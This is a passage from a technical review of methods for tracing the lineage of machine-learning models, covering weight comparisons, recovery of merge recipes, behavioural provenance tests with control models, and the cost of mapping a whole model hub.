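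Something like this may have happened with two models in the Qwen3-8B family, OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1. The test counts both as direct children of Qwen3-8B, but their names suggest that the second was trained from the first, which would make Qwen3-8B its grandparent. The cosine between their changes is 0.9985, and the method gets the direction wrong whenever one of them serves as the witness for the other. The labels in this test also come from Hugging Face metadata, so the test has the same circularity as the Model Atlas test.

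Most of the other errors involve very similar siblings or a child that barely differs from its parent. The model finetune_smollm2_python accounts for ten of the 73 errors made with the full cosine. Some witnesses had moved more than 50,000 times as far from the base model as this model had, so they were almost equally far from parent and child.

Pruning all of a model's descendants can defeat the method. When the researchers set the smallest 10% of weights to zero in every descendant of GPT-2, the full cosine got only 53.3% of directions right, about the same as guessing. With 30% set to zero, it got 17.8% right, much worse than guessing. Pruning probably removes many of the same weights from every child, so the children all move in a similar direction and become closer to one another than to the parent. Pruning only the child in question did much less damage, and 80% of directions were still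 correct after half its weights were removed.

To test longer lines of descent, the researchers trained five chains of models themselves, so the lineage labels don't depend on what anyone declared. They fine-tuned each chain's base model on exam questions, then on chat, then on medical questions, saving a model after each stage. The method requires knowing which model is the base. For each of the three later models, it averages the cosines between the direction from that model to the base and the directions from it to the other two.

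If the three changes are equally large and unrelated, this average is 0 for the first model, about 0.35 for the second and 0.70 for the third. The real averages rose in the same order in all five chains. Sorting the models by distance from the base would also work in this idealised case, so the result doesn't show that the more complicated score is necessary.

Distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings was harder than finding the direction of descent. With one witness and a threshold learned from other families, the full cosine reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, which is the average of its accuracies on parent-child pairs and on siblings. The 16 families contain 160 parent-child pairs and 771 sibling pairs. If the method is equally accurate on both kinds, it would correctly identify about 132 parent-child pairs and mislabel about 136 sibling pairs, so roughly half of the pairs it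 labeled parent-child would be siblings.

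## Identifying models with several parents

A method that gives every model one parent can identify at most one of a merged model's parents. If Damson is a merge of Birch and Cedar but the method names only Birch as its parent, someone who finds a fault in Cedar won't learn that Damson needs checking too. Horwitz and colleagues list predicting several parents among the field's open problems.

Comparing the merge with each candidate in turn isn't enough to identify its parents. *AttnDiff* (2026), a study of fingerprints for language models, tested EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models for Japanese and mathematics. The cosine between its weights and those of its parents was 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. These scores show that all three are relatives, but not how much each contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine between fine-tuned versions of a shared base at 0.99 or more, so another model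 fine-tuned from the same base could score almost as high without having contributed anything.

*AttnDiff* also counts FuseLLM-7B as a merge of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT, although its developers combined the models' outputs instead of their weights. FuseLLM-7B's cosine similarity is 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.019 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT. In the terms used here, Llama 2 is its only parent and the other two are teachers.

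### What merging software records

Many people merge language models with Arcee's *mergekit*, a free toolkit that writes a model card for every merge. In one version of the card-writing code (Goddard, 2024), the program includes the full recipe in the card and fills in the base_model entry. Users can edit or replace the card before they upload the model.

The program omits any parent the user loaded from their own disk from that entry, although the path still appears in the card's text. This probably affects merges made in several stages, which mergekit also supports, because the later stages use the results of earlier ones and the user may never upload those intermediate models.

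If the entry is blank, the merge recipe may still be in a separate file, mergekit_config.yml. An automated account, Librarian Bot, took one merge's parents from this file and proposed adding them to the model card in a request also titled *Librarian Bot*. A user who wanted to trace the genealogy of merged models made a similar proposal, *Add base model metadata to model card*, which the uploader Weyaxi accepted.

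A merged model may have no recipe file, either because the developer averaged the weights with a home-made script or because someone deleted the file. The weights are then the only evidence of how the developer made the merge.

### A merge as a weighted sum

The simplest merging methods multiply each parent's weights by a number, here called its share, and add up the results. Rearranging the formula for task arithmetic, where B is the shared base, gives the same kind of sum:

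$$B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B) = \Big(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big) B + \sum_i \lambda_i W_i$$

The shares on the right, including the base's, always add up to one. If the λ values alone add up to one, the base's share is zero. Goddard's code still lists the base in the base_model entry, so a declared parent of a merge may have contributed nothing of its own.

Other popular methods only approximate a weighted sum. Slerp moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, but for similar parents the difference is tiny. When the parents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a halfway slerp gives each a weight of 0.501 instead of 0.5.

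DARE deletes a random part of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps 60% of them, a change of 3 has a 60% chance of becoming 5 and otherwise becomes 0, so the average is still 3. TIES drops small changes and those whose sign disagrees with the majority. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the errors from both methods average out. This is convincing for DARE, whose deletions are random, but less so for TIES, which chooses what to delete by size and sign.

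The parents' shares can also vary within a model. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a method that searches for a separate mixing ratio for every tensor. Each tensor is still a weighted sum of the parents' tensors, but no single set of shares describes the whole model.

Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, the sampled values obey the same sum as the full tensors:

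$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here y is the list of values sampled from the suspected merge, xᵢ is the list from candidate i, and αᵢ is that candidate's share. Given y and every xᵢ, the program searches for the shares that minimize the squared error.

### Why the shares must add up to one

According to Bin Adil and Aamir, this fit fails in practice if the shares can take any values, because the candidates are so alike. In an example with three weights per model, Damson is 70% Birch and 30% Cedar, but a little training after the merge has moved its third weight from 100 to 100.5.

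| Model | Weights | Difference from Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Birch | 102, 100, 100 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Cedar | 100, 102, 100 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Damson | 101.4, 100.6, 100.5 | 1.4, 0.6, 0.5 |

An unconstrained fit reproduces Damson perfectly with shares of 0.505 for Alder, 0.45 for Birch and 0.05 for Cedar. These shares are plausible but badly wrong. The fit explains the extra 0.5 by raising the total of the shares to 1.005, which adds 0.5 to every predicted weight. It then compensates by reducing the shares of Birch and Cedar.

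If the shares must add up to one, the fit can't do this. Alder's share is then whatever the others leave over, and the problem becomes one about differences from Alder:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - x_0)$$

Here x₀ is the shared base, and each βᵢ is the share of one of the other candidates. Damson's first difference, 1.4, is 0.7 times Birch's, and its second, 0.6, is 0.3 times Cedar's. The fit therefore gives the correct shares, 0.7 for Birch, 0.3 for Cedar and zero for Alder. The 0.5 in the third position remains as a residual, which no mixture can reproduce.

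The second fit is stable because Birch and Cedar changed in different directions, as siblings in *Witness Overlap* usually did. Nearly identical siblings make a fit unstable. If Birch had an exact copy, 35% of each would fit Damson just as well as 70% of Birch. modelDNA warns the user when the correlation between two candidates' changes exceeds 0.95.

### When a good fit counts as a merge

The program can calculate shares for any model, including one that isn't a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir test whether a model is a merge by measuring how much of the residual left by the best single candidate disappears when the program uses a mixture. The overall match between the mixture and the model can't show this, because every model in the family resembles the shared base.

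Birch is the best single candidate for Damson, at a squared distance of 0.97. The mixture reduces the squared distance to 0.25, about 74% less, which gives a score of 0.74.

An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge with further fine-tuning scores around 0.4. An unmerged sibling of one candidate scores around 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set the threshold for reporting a merge at 0.30.

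They attribute the sibling's score to a chance improvement from adding an irrelevant candidate. Simple geometry gives the same figure if the tool uses squared distances. Suppose the sibling and two candidates are all fine-tuned from the same base, with equally large changes in unrelated directions. If each is at a squared distance of 1 from the base, the sibling's squared distance is 2 from either candidate but 1.5 from their midpoint, so the mixture removes a quarter of the residual.

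With three such candidates, the mixture would remove a third, which is above the threshold. A longer list of candidates could therefore make an ordinary fine-tuned model look like a merge. Including the shared base as a candidate should prevent this, because the base is closer to the sibling than any mixture of the others.

### Three models with public histories

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three derivatives of Mistral-7B whose histories are public. The first, mlabonne's *NeuralPipe-7B-slerp*, is a slerp merge of mistral-ft-optimized-1218 and NeuralHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. In mlabonne's recipe, the share of NeuralHermes in the attention tensors starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and reaches 1 in the last. In the feed-forward tensors, which do most of the processing between attention steps, its share is one minus those values. In all other tensors, it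 is 0.5.

Fitting each layer separately recovered both curves. The correlation with the published shares was 0.999 for attention, with a largest error of 0.048, and 0.970 for the feed-forward tensors. The feed-forward curve deviated visibly only in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and nearly any share would fit. The mixture removed 78% of the residual, so the tool correctly reported a merge.

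A single fit for the whole model gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356, but the published curves for the recipe average half for each parent. The fit probably gives more influence to the tensors in which the parents differ most.

The second test was a merge of three models. The recipe mlabonne published in *Monarch-7B* combines DARE and TIES and uses Mistral-7B as the shared base.

| Candidate | Published share | Recovered share |
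|---|---|---|
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

All the recovered shares are within about 0.011 of the recipe. But the mixture removed only 21.9% of the residual, so the tool labeled the result "ambiguous" instead of reporting a merge. DARE's random deletions had added noise about as large as the parents' changes. Lowering the threshold enough to accept Monarch wouldn't solve this, because it would also accept a sibling that isn't a merge, which scored 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the pattern of the residual, since DARE leaves a few large errors that follow the parents' changes, while later fine-tuning doesn't.

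Monarch is also a weak test of whether the method can separate similar parents. The changes in two of its three parents have a correlation of 0.987, which triggered the tool's warning. The published shares of any two parents differ by at most 0.06, so splitting the similar pair's total evenly would have produced an error of no more than 0.03 in each share.

The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch. Given Monarch and two decoys as candidates, the fit assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 and the decoys roughly zero, and the tool reported a single parent. Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the model's "true immediate ancestor". However, mlabonne writes in *AlphaMonarch-7B* that the model is a fine-tuned version of NeuralMonarch-7B, and in *NeuralMonarch-7B* that NeuralMonarch-7B is itself a fine-tuned version of Monarch, which makes Monarch the grandparent.

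The mistake may come from the hub, because AlphaMonarch's model tree also lists Monarch as the base model. The fit couldn't have corrected it, since NeuralMonarch wasn't among the candidates. The tool correctly ruled out a merge of the three candidates, but it identified an ancestor of AlphaMonarch rather than its parent.

Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. The tool certified one of the two merges. Only one of the three models wasn't a merge, so the test provides almost no evidence of how often the tool would mistake an ordinary fine-tuned model for a merge. All three models also come from the same uploader and share a base model.

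### Choosing the candidates

The fit can only divide a model among the candidates the user supplies. During development, Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool more distant ancestors of AlphaMonarch but left out Monarch. One of those ancestors received a share of 0.44, which looks like a model's weight in a merge. The score stayed below the threshold, so the tool didn't report a merge.

The threshold won't always prevent this error. Elm is a quantized copy of Damson, so it's almost exactly 70% Birch and 30% Cedar. If a user lists those two and leaves out Damson, the tool would probably report a merge with a high score, although Elm has only one parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's figure of 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning implies that the tool would also report a merge for fine-tuned descendants. A positive result therefore means the model is either a merge of the candidates or a descendant of such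 a merge.

Other methods also have trouble when the true parent isn't on the list. All the existing methods compared in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) lost accuracy in this case. The paper proposes a test that returns every candidate that qualifies as a parent, or an empty set if none does. modelDNA's shares can't show that no candidate qualifies, because they have to add up to one, so the user has to rely on the score.

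Finding good candidate parents is hard on a large hub. The Mistral-7B family has about 17,500 models, which form some 153 million possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. modelDNA's ordinary scan flags a possible merge only when a model matches bases from two different families. Most merges combine related models, so the scan will usually miss them, as it missed AlphaMonarch's merged ancestry.

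Some merges don't fit the weighted-sum model. mergekit's "nearswap" method blends two models only where their weights are already similar, so one share per tensor can't describe the result. Its "passthrough" method copies whole layers and can stack them into a deeper model. modelDNA rejects such a stack because the layers no longer line up. Tensor hashes might identify its sources, since each copied tensor should match its original exactly unless the maker trained the model further or changed its number format.

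## Inferring descent from how models behave

Outsiders can't compare a model's weights with another's if the company that made it offers it only through an API, an online service that takes a prompt and returns an answer. Even when both models are public, differing layer counts or a packed low-precision format can make weight-based tests fail, as happened with SOLAR-10.7B. In these cases, the remaining evidence is what the models produce when given the same input.

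One advantage of behaviour as evidence is that reordering a model's neurons doesn't change it. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that output-only tests are less reliable than tests with access to a model's internals, because outputs are more random and less stable.

Testers also differ in how much of the output they can see. Some services return a probability for every possible next token, while others return only text. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for a common mixed case, in which the tester has the suspected parent's probabilities but only text from the other model.

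### A test with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for disputes in which a company releases a model under a restrictive licence and a startup fine-tunes it, sells API access to the result, and claims to have trained it from scratch. The company can send prompts to the startup's model but can't see its weights or training data.

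The test has four steps:

1. Collect random prompts. These are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", that could continue in many ways.
2. Send the same prompts to the tested model, the suspected parent and several control models, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspected parent and each control give the same token as the tested model.
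4. Check whether the suspected parent agrees with the tested model more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model would continue it with "be". For T prompts, the agreement between models f and g is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't.

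A control is a model that the tester knows is not an ancestor of the tested model, ideally one with the same purpose as the suspected parent. Controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. In one of the study's two collections, pairs of pretrained models chose the same token for 33% of prompts on average. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which uses specially constructed prompts, also found that raw agreement can't reliably separate derivatives from unrelated models.

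Suppose Birch, the medical model fine-tuned from Alder, is available only through an API, and Alder's developer wants to test its descent. The developer gives 1,000 prompts to Alder, Birch and three unrelated models that serve as controls. The controls are Willow, Hazel and Rowan, and Rowan is also a medical model.

| Model | Agreement with Birch | p-value for Alder's lead | Highest p-value allowed |
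|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 52% | | |
| Willow | 36% | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Hazel | 41% | below 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Rowan | 48% | 0.037 | 0.050 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if Alder and the control really agreed with Birch equally often. The test gets it from a z-score, which divides the gap between the two rates by its typical random error:

$$z = \frac{\mu_{\text{Alder}} - \mu_{\text{Rowan}}}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}} = \frac{0.52-0.48}{0.0224} \approx 1.79$$

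Here μ̄ is the average of the two rates. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2, and the largest at most 0.05. Alder passes all three, so the test identifies Birch as its descendant. With the same rates but only 500 prompts, the p-value against Rowan would be about 0.10, and the test would miss the link.

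The 5% limit covers only the risk that Alder's lead over a control is due to chance, not the risk that Alder really does agree more often with Birch for a reason other than descent.

### How the test performed

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models, over 600 in all. Bench-A has ten popular pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tuned derivatives of each. Bench-B has smaller models, including 57 pretrained ones, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known relative in the collection.

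The correct answers for Bench-A are the parents that uploaders declared. For Bench-B, the researchers also inferred parents from names, descriptions and similar weights, so its labels are less reliable.

In the main experiment, which started without a suspected parent, the program picked the pretrained model that agreed most often with the tested model, then checked whether that model's lead over all the others was significant.

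| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The paper's headline figures of 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall are for 3,000 prompts, where recall was 89% on Bench-A and 82% on Bench-B. In five runs with different random sets of 1,000 prompts, recall was 83–86% on Bench-A and 66–68% on Bench-B, so the choice of prompts made little difference. With only 1,000 prompts, the test would probably miss about a third of derivatives among models like those in Bench-B.

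About 500 prompts on which the pretrained models tend to disagree worked as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the standard statistical guarantee no longer applies, because prompts chosen this way aren't independent.

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. With more data, the test can detect smaller differences in similarity, some of which are unrelated to descent. Recall is also limited because the true parent had the highest agreement for only 93% of the derivatives in Bench-A and 89% in Bench-B.

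Precision came close to 100% when the researchers named one suspected parent for each model. However, they picked the false suspects at random, so the program's wrong guesses rarely matched them. In a real dispute, people suspect a model because it behaves like the tested one, and the program is most likely to make mistakes with such similar models.

The 4-billion-weight limit came from the memory of the researchers' graphics cards. Later behavioural studies covered models with 70 billion and 671 billion weights, but they only sorted models into families or into related and unrelated pairs. The closest successor to this test used models of up to about 3 billion weights. How well the test identifies the parent of a much larger model therefore seems to be unknown.

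### Placing many models at once

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses a method from population genetics to measure the distance between every two models in a collection. Testing one suspected relative at a time is less practical for mapping. The method treats prompts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. Each model continues 128 snippets of mathematical text or computer code 32 times, which takes 4,096 queries. The program keeps only the first four characters of each continuation, because different models split words into different tokens.

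For two models P and Q, the similarity is

$$S(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P(a|g)\,Q(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}Q(a|g)^2\right)}}$$

where P(a|g) is how often model P gives continuation a to prompt g. Suppose there is only one prompt. If P answers "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, while Q gives each answer half the time, their similarity is about 0.89. The distance is the negative logarithm of this, about 0.11. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining then builds a tree that fits all the distances.

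Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models, with up to 176 billion weights, and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups. For five descendants of Mistral-7B, the method recovered the shape of the known tree, although it put the root in the wrong place when the prompts were code.

The algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch because biologists usually build these trees for living species whose common ancestors are extinct. Mistral-7B therefore appears next to its derivatives OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr instead of above them, so the resulting trees are not lineage graphs.

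In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of whole answers instead of their first few characters. Each of 305 models answered 600 questions from six standard tests. A separate language model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers joined each model's lists and compressed the result to 128 numbers by random projection, a technique that roughly preserves distances. They then trained a classifier on known pairs to tell related models from unrelated ones.

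The researchers took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's model tree and added 83 random pairs, which they assumed were unrelated. The classifier was correct about 92% to 93% of the time, depending on which language model converted the answers. A classifier using PhyloLM's distances was correct 74% of the time. Each test used only a fifth of the pairs, or about 33, and random pairs are fairly easy to recognise as unrelated.

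Wu and colleagues argue that many of the classifier's false positives are real relationships missing from the model tree. That may be true of some pairs within the Qwen series, but other pairs on their list look like ordinary errors. The list pairs a 0.6-billion-weight derivative of Qwen3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and falcon-7b-instruct with a Qwen coding model.

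An even simpler method uses single-word answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Ten tasks in four languages made 40 questions, and most models answered each one 30 times. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

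The study covered 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The method assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers. This was correct for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. The score treats 17 models from assorted companies as a single family labelled "other". Without them, it would be about 66%. The method identified 90% of the GPT models but only 58% of the Llama models.

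| Source | Models | Evidence from each model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | 156 | first four characters after 128 prompts | group models by distance | clear groups for several families |
| Wu and colleagues | 305 | full answers to 600 questions | related or not | 92–93% correct, 50% by chance |
| Bruckner | 165 | one-word answers to 40 questions | name the family | 59.5% correct, 18.4% by chance |

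Choosing among 19 family labels is much harder than answering yes or no, so the last two scores don't show that full answers work better than single words. None of the three tasks requires finding the direct parent.

### Returning a set of possible ancestors

The test in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, which can return several candidates or none, works by elimination:

1. Measure how far each candidate's answers are from the tested model's, prompt by prompt.
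2. Find the closest candidate and check whether it is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally far away.
3. If it is, move it into the answer set and repeat the test on the remaining candidates.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

For the check in step 2, the program shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which some candidate stands out at least as much as the closest one did before shuffling.

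The researchers tested the method on 455 models. When two true ancestors were among 50 candidates, the answer set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. They normally used 100,000 prompts, compared with 3,000 in the earlier test.

The method guarantees that, at the usual setting, the chance that the set includes every true source approaches at least 95% as the number of prompts grows. But the proof defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the tested model, so the guarantee applies to ancestors only if those candidates are the ancestors.

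The proof covers only sources that are tied for closest. This usually excludes grandparents, because the paper's own measurements show that similarity declines from parent to grandparent. Under the proof's definition, at least one candidate also always counts as a "true source", even if every candidate is unrelated.

With enough prompts, the stopping rule could also let the program keep adding unrelated models to the set, because they are never all exactly equally distant from the tested model. This wasn't a serious problem in the experiments, where the sets stayed small. But the researchers drew the unrelated candidates at random, and acknowledge that models from the same family as the true parent can cause mistakes.

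### Tracing images to a family of generators

An investigator may have only a batch of pictures from an image generator and no way to prompt the model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LineagePrint for this situation. The method starts with a network trained to tell generated images from real ones and keeps only the features that best separate a set of known generators. It averages these features over the batch and finds the known base model with the closest average. To cancel out the effects of compression and resizing, it needs other generated images that have gone through the same processing.

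The main lineage test used batches of 16 images from the Stable Diffusion family and its relatives. LineagePrint traced eight close relatives, including lightly fine-tuned models and merges, to the correct base model in 551 of 576 batches. For five models heavily fine-tuned towards a distinct style, such as anime, it succeeded in only 1 of 360 batches.

It could also distinguish shared design from shared descent, at least in one case. Playground v2 has the same architecture as SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its images were about as far from SDXL's as from those of two older Stable Diffusion families.

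But changing one component can be enough to make LineagePrint's attribution wrong. An image generator of this type first produces a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. When the researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 batches to version 2.1. Changing the image size also caused errors, and at 512 pixels, no batch from SDXL kept its original attribution.

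### When similar behaviour misleads

A badly chosen control can make an ordinary resemblance look like a family link. In the worked example, suppose the tester suspects Rowan instead of Alder and leaves Alder out of the comparison. Rowan agrees with Birch on 48% of prompts, compared with 41% for Hazel and 36% for Willow. The p-value against Hazel is about 0.0008, so the tester would wrongly conclude that Rowan is Birch's parent, when the two agree so often only because both are medical models.

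The opposite mistake is to use a relative of the suspected parent as a control. Cedar, Alder's other child, might agree with Birch almost as often as Alder does, and the test would then miss the true link.

Nikolić and colleagues measured how much the controls matter by choosing just four at random. Precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes many specialised models. A tester who knows the field can choose better controls, but a program scanning a hub would have to choose them automatically for every kind of model.

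Shared training data is harder to rule out. In Bench-B, gpt2-large and gpt2-medium produced the same token for 64% of prompts, almost twice the average for pretrained models, although they differ in size and neither is a copy of the other. NVIDIA's megatron-gpt2-345m matched gpt2-medium on 62%. This two-point gap is too small to be significant with 1,000 prompts. With 10,000, it would be significant, and the test could then identify gpt2-large as the parent of gpt2-medium.

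PhyloLM's trees also mix OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, although separate organisations trained them. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since each model learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

Heavy fine-tuning causes the opposite error, in which the test misses a real relationship. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is a documented derivative of Llama, but its one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, and weaker still if the maker wants to avoid detection. Nikolić and colleagues and *Stemma* both assume that nobody has altered the model or its interface to fool the test.

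The change in behaviour isn't proportional to the amount of training either. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten maths examples, its LLM DNA moved by 0.69, compared with 0.80 for 10,000 examples. Part of the first shift may be due to randomness in the sampled answers.

Distillation is the most serious problem, because its purpose is to make one model behave like another. If Willow's developer trained it from scratch on Alder's answers, Willow could agree with Alder more than with any control, even though it contains none of Alder's weights. None of the behavioural studies seems to have checked how often models distilled this way are mistaken for derivatives.

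Some studies don't count it as an error to identify a distilled model as a descendant of its teacher. Wu and colleagues include distillation in their definition of how models evolve, and the provenance-set study accepts distilled models as derivatives if the uploader declared the teacher as the base model. This may suit a company whose licence forbids training on its model's outputs, but it doesn't suit a map of descent by weights.

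LLM DNA correctly placed the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which have Qwen parents and DeepSeek-R1 as their teacher, near other Qwen models. But the study included no model above 70 billion weights, and DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, so it couldn't show whether these models behave even more like their teacher.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats detecting distillation and detecting derivatives as separate tasks. Existing methods for detecting distillation often depend on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the owner adds to the teacher's outputs and that a student picks up in training. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a version that favours the words most likely to leave a trace in the student. In one comparison, with the teacher's answers equally accurate, it lowered the expected p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. A watermark can reveal a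 student even when no weights were copied, but the owner has to add it before the distillation.

The way a company runs a model also affects its behaviour. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model. In ten of these pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than the answers from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Possible reasons include quantization and updated weights.

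Bruckner's most striking match was between Palmyra-X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-235B. Their distance was 0.141, almost exactly the typical distance between two samples of answers from the same model (0.140). Different models were typically 0.463 apart. Writer might be using Qwen's weights, either unchanged or lightly fine-tuned, or it might have trained a separate model to imitate Qwen very closely without using those weights. One-word answers can't show which of these happened, so finding out would require access to Palmyra's weights or reliable records of its training.

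## What a hub-wide map costs and how much it covers

Studies of model descent often give their size as a number of models, but that can mean the number on the study's starting list, the number with a known parent or child, or the number whose weights or behaviour the study examined. Within a single study, the first can be over a thousand times the last.

| Effort | Models listed | Known links | Weights or behaviour examined |
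|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 191,072 fine-tuning links | none |
| Horwitz and colleagues (Model Atlas) | 1.3 million | about 400,000 models | hundreds, in three families |
| *Towards Imputation* (SemFin) | 1,048,575 | 150,951 links | none |
| Wang and colleagues (ZipLLM) | about 449,000 language models | 447,457 models labeled as fine-tuned | 311 compared in pairs, 1,742 compressed |
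| Bin Adil and Aamir (modelDNA) | 55 | 15 test models with documented parents | 55 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | over 600 | 483 derivatives | over 600 |

The 191,072 links cover only fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues compared licences using 320,065 parent-child links, presumably of all types. SemFin's list has exactly as many entries as an Excel sheet can hold below a header row, so a spreadsheet may have cut it short. Wang and colleagues write that fine-tuned models make up 99.64% of all models, which is plausible only if their total excludes the many models without usable metadata.

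Nobody appears to have published a map based on comparing the weights of hundreds of thousands of models. The weight comparisons in the table cover at most a couple of thousand models. Wang and colleagues hashed millions of files, but hashing finds only exact copies.

Studies based on model behaviour are no larger. In November 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tested a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. The test covered 25 trees that the researchers had built, each with seven or nine models. The method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the original training examples.

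### Reading the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir give the figures needed to estimate how much data and time it would take to fingerprint a whole hub. For a model with seven billion weights, their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes over an ordinary internet connection. They put the number of repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026.

| | One model | 2.9 million models |
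|---|---|---|
| Data read | 100–300 MB | 290–870 TB |
| Time on one machine | 2 minutes | 11 years |
| Time on a thousand machines | | 4 days |
| Stored fingerprints | 1.5 MB | 4.4 TB |

These totals extrapolate from seven-billion-weight models, and nobody has tested them. They are probably too high, because the average model that the tool can read seems to be smaller. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the average fine-tuned language model took up 7.2 gigabytes in early 2025, about half the size of a typical seven-billion-weight model.

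Very large models would not raise the total much because the tool samples about 524,000 weights from each large matrix, regardless of its size. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven such matrices in each of 32 layers needs about 235 megabytes. A model with 80 layers and 70 billion weights would need about 590 megabytes, less than half a percent of its full size.

Reading complete files would mean downloading far more data. Public models on Hugging Face took up over 14 petabytes (14,000 terabytes) in early 2025, at least 16 times the estimate for sampling. *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool from the networking company Cisco, downloads a model's weight files the first time it examines the model, so running it on the whole hub would require downloading all that data.

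Even the sampling plan would need Hugging Face's cooperation, because the hub would have to send out 0.8 to 2.5 gigabytes every second for the work to finish in four days. Laufer and colleagues consulted the company's staff just to collect metadata. Keeping the map up to date would be much easier. Each day's 2,500 new models would take about 83 machine-hours to process, which four machines running continuously could handle.

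### Comparing the fingerprints

Once the fingerprints exist, the next cost is comparing them. The number of possible pairs among n models is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{(2.9 \times 10^6)^2}{2} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{12}$$

or about 4.2 trillion. Comparing every model only with modelDNA's 37 reference models takes about 107 million comparisons, roughly 39,000 times fewer. If each comparison took a thousandth of a second, one machine would need 133 years for all pairs and 30 hours for the reference models.

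The option that takes less compute also gives a less useful answer. It can place Elm in Alder's family if Alder is a reference model, but it can't identify Damson as Elm's parent. A program could first sort models into families and then compare all pairs within each family. The Qwen family alone, with over 170,000 models, has about 14 billion pairs, which would take one machine 167 days at the same speed.

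A simple check of layer counts removes many of these pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir's public graph covers 55 models, which form 1,485 possible pairs. Only 475 of those pairs had matching layer counts, so the tool compared just those and found 116 links. A tree of 55 models would have only 54 links, so many of the 116 presumably join more distant relatives instead of parents and children.

Horwitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each comparison by representing a model with 100 randomly chosen neurons. If each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, that leaves about 410,000 numbers instead of seven billion. They report that accuracy hardly changed. For Stable Diffusion, they sampled only neurons in the attention layers, because adapters usually change those layers and a sample from elsewhere could miss the differences.

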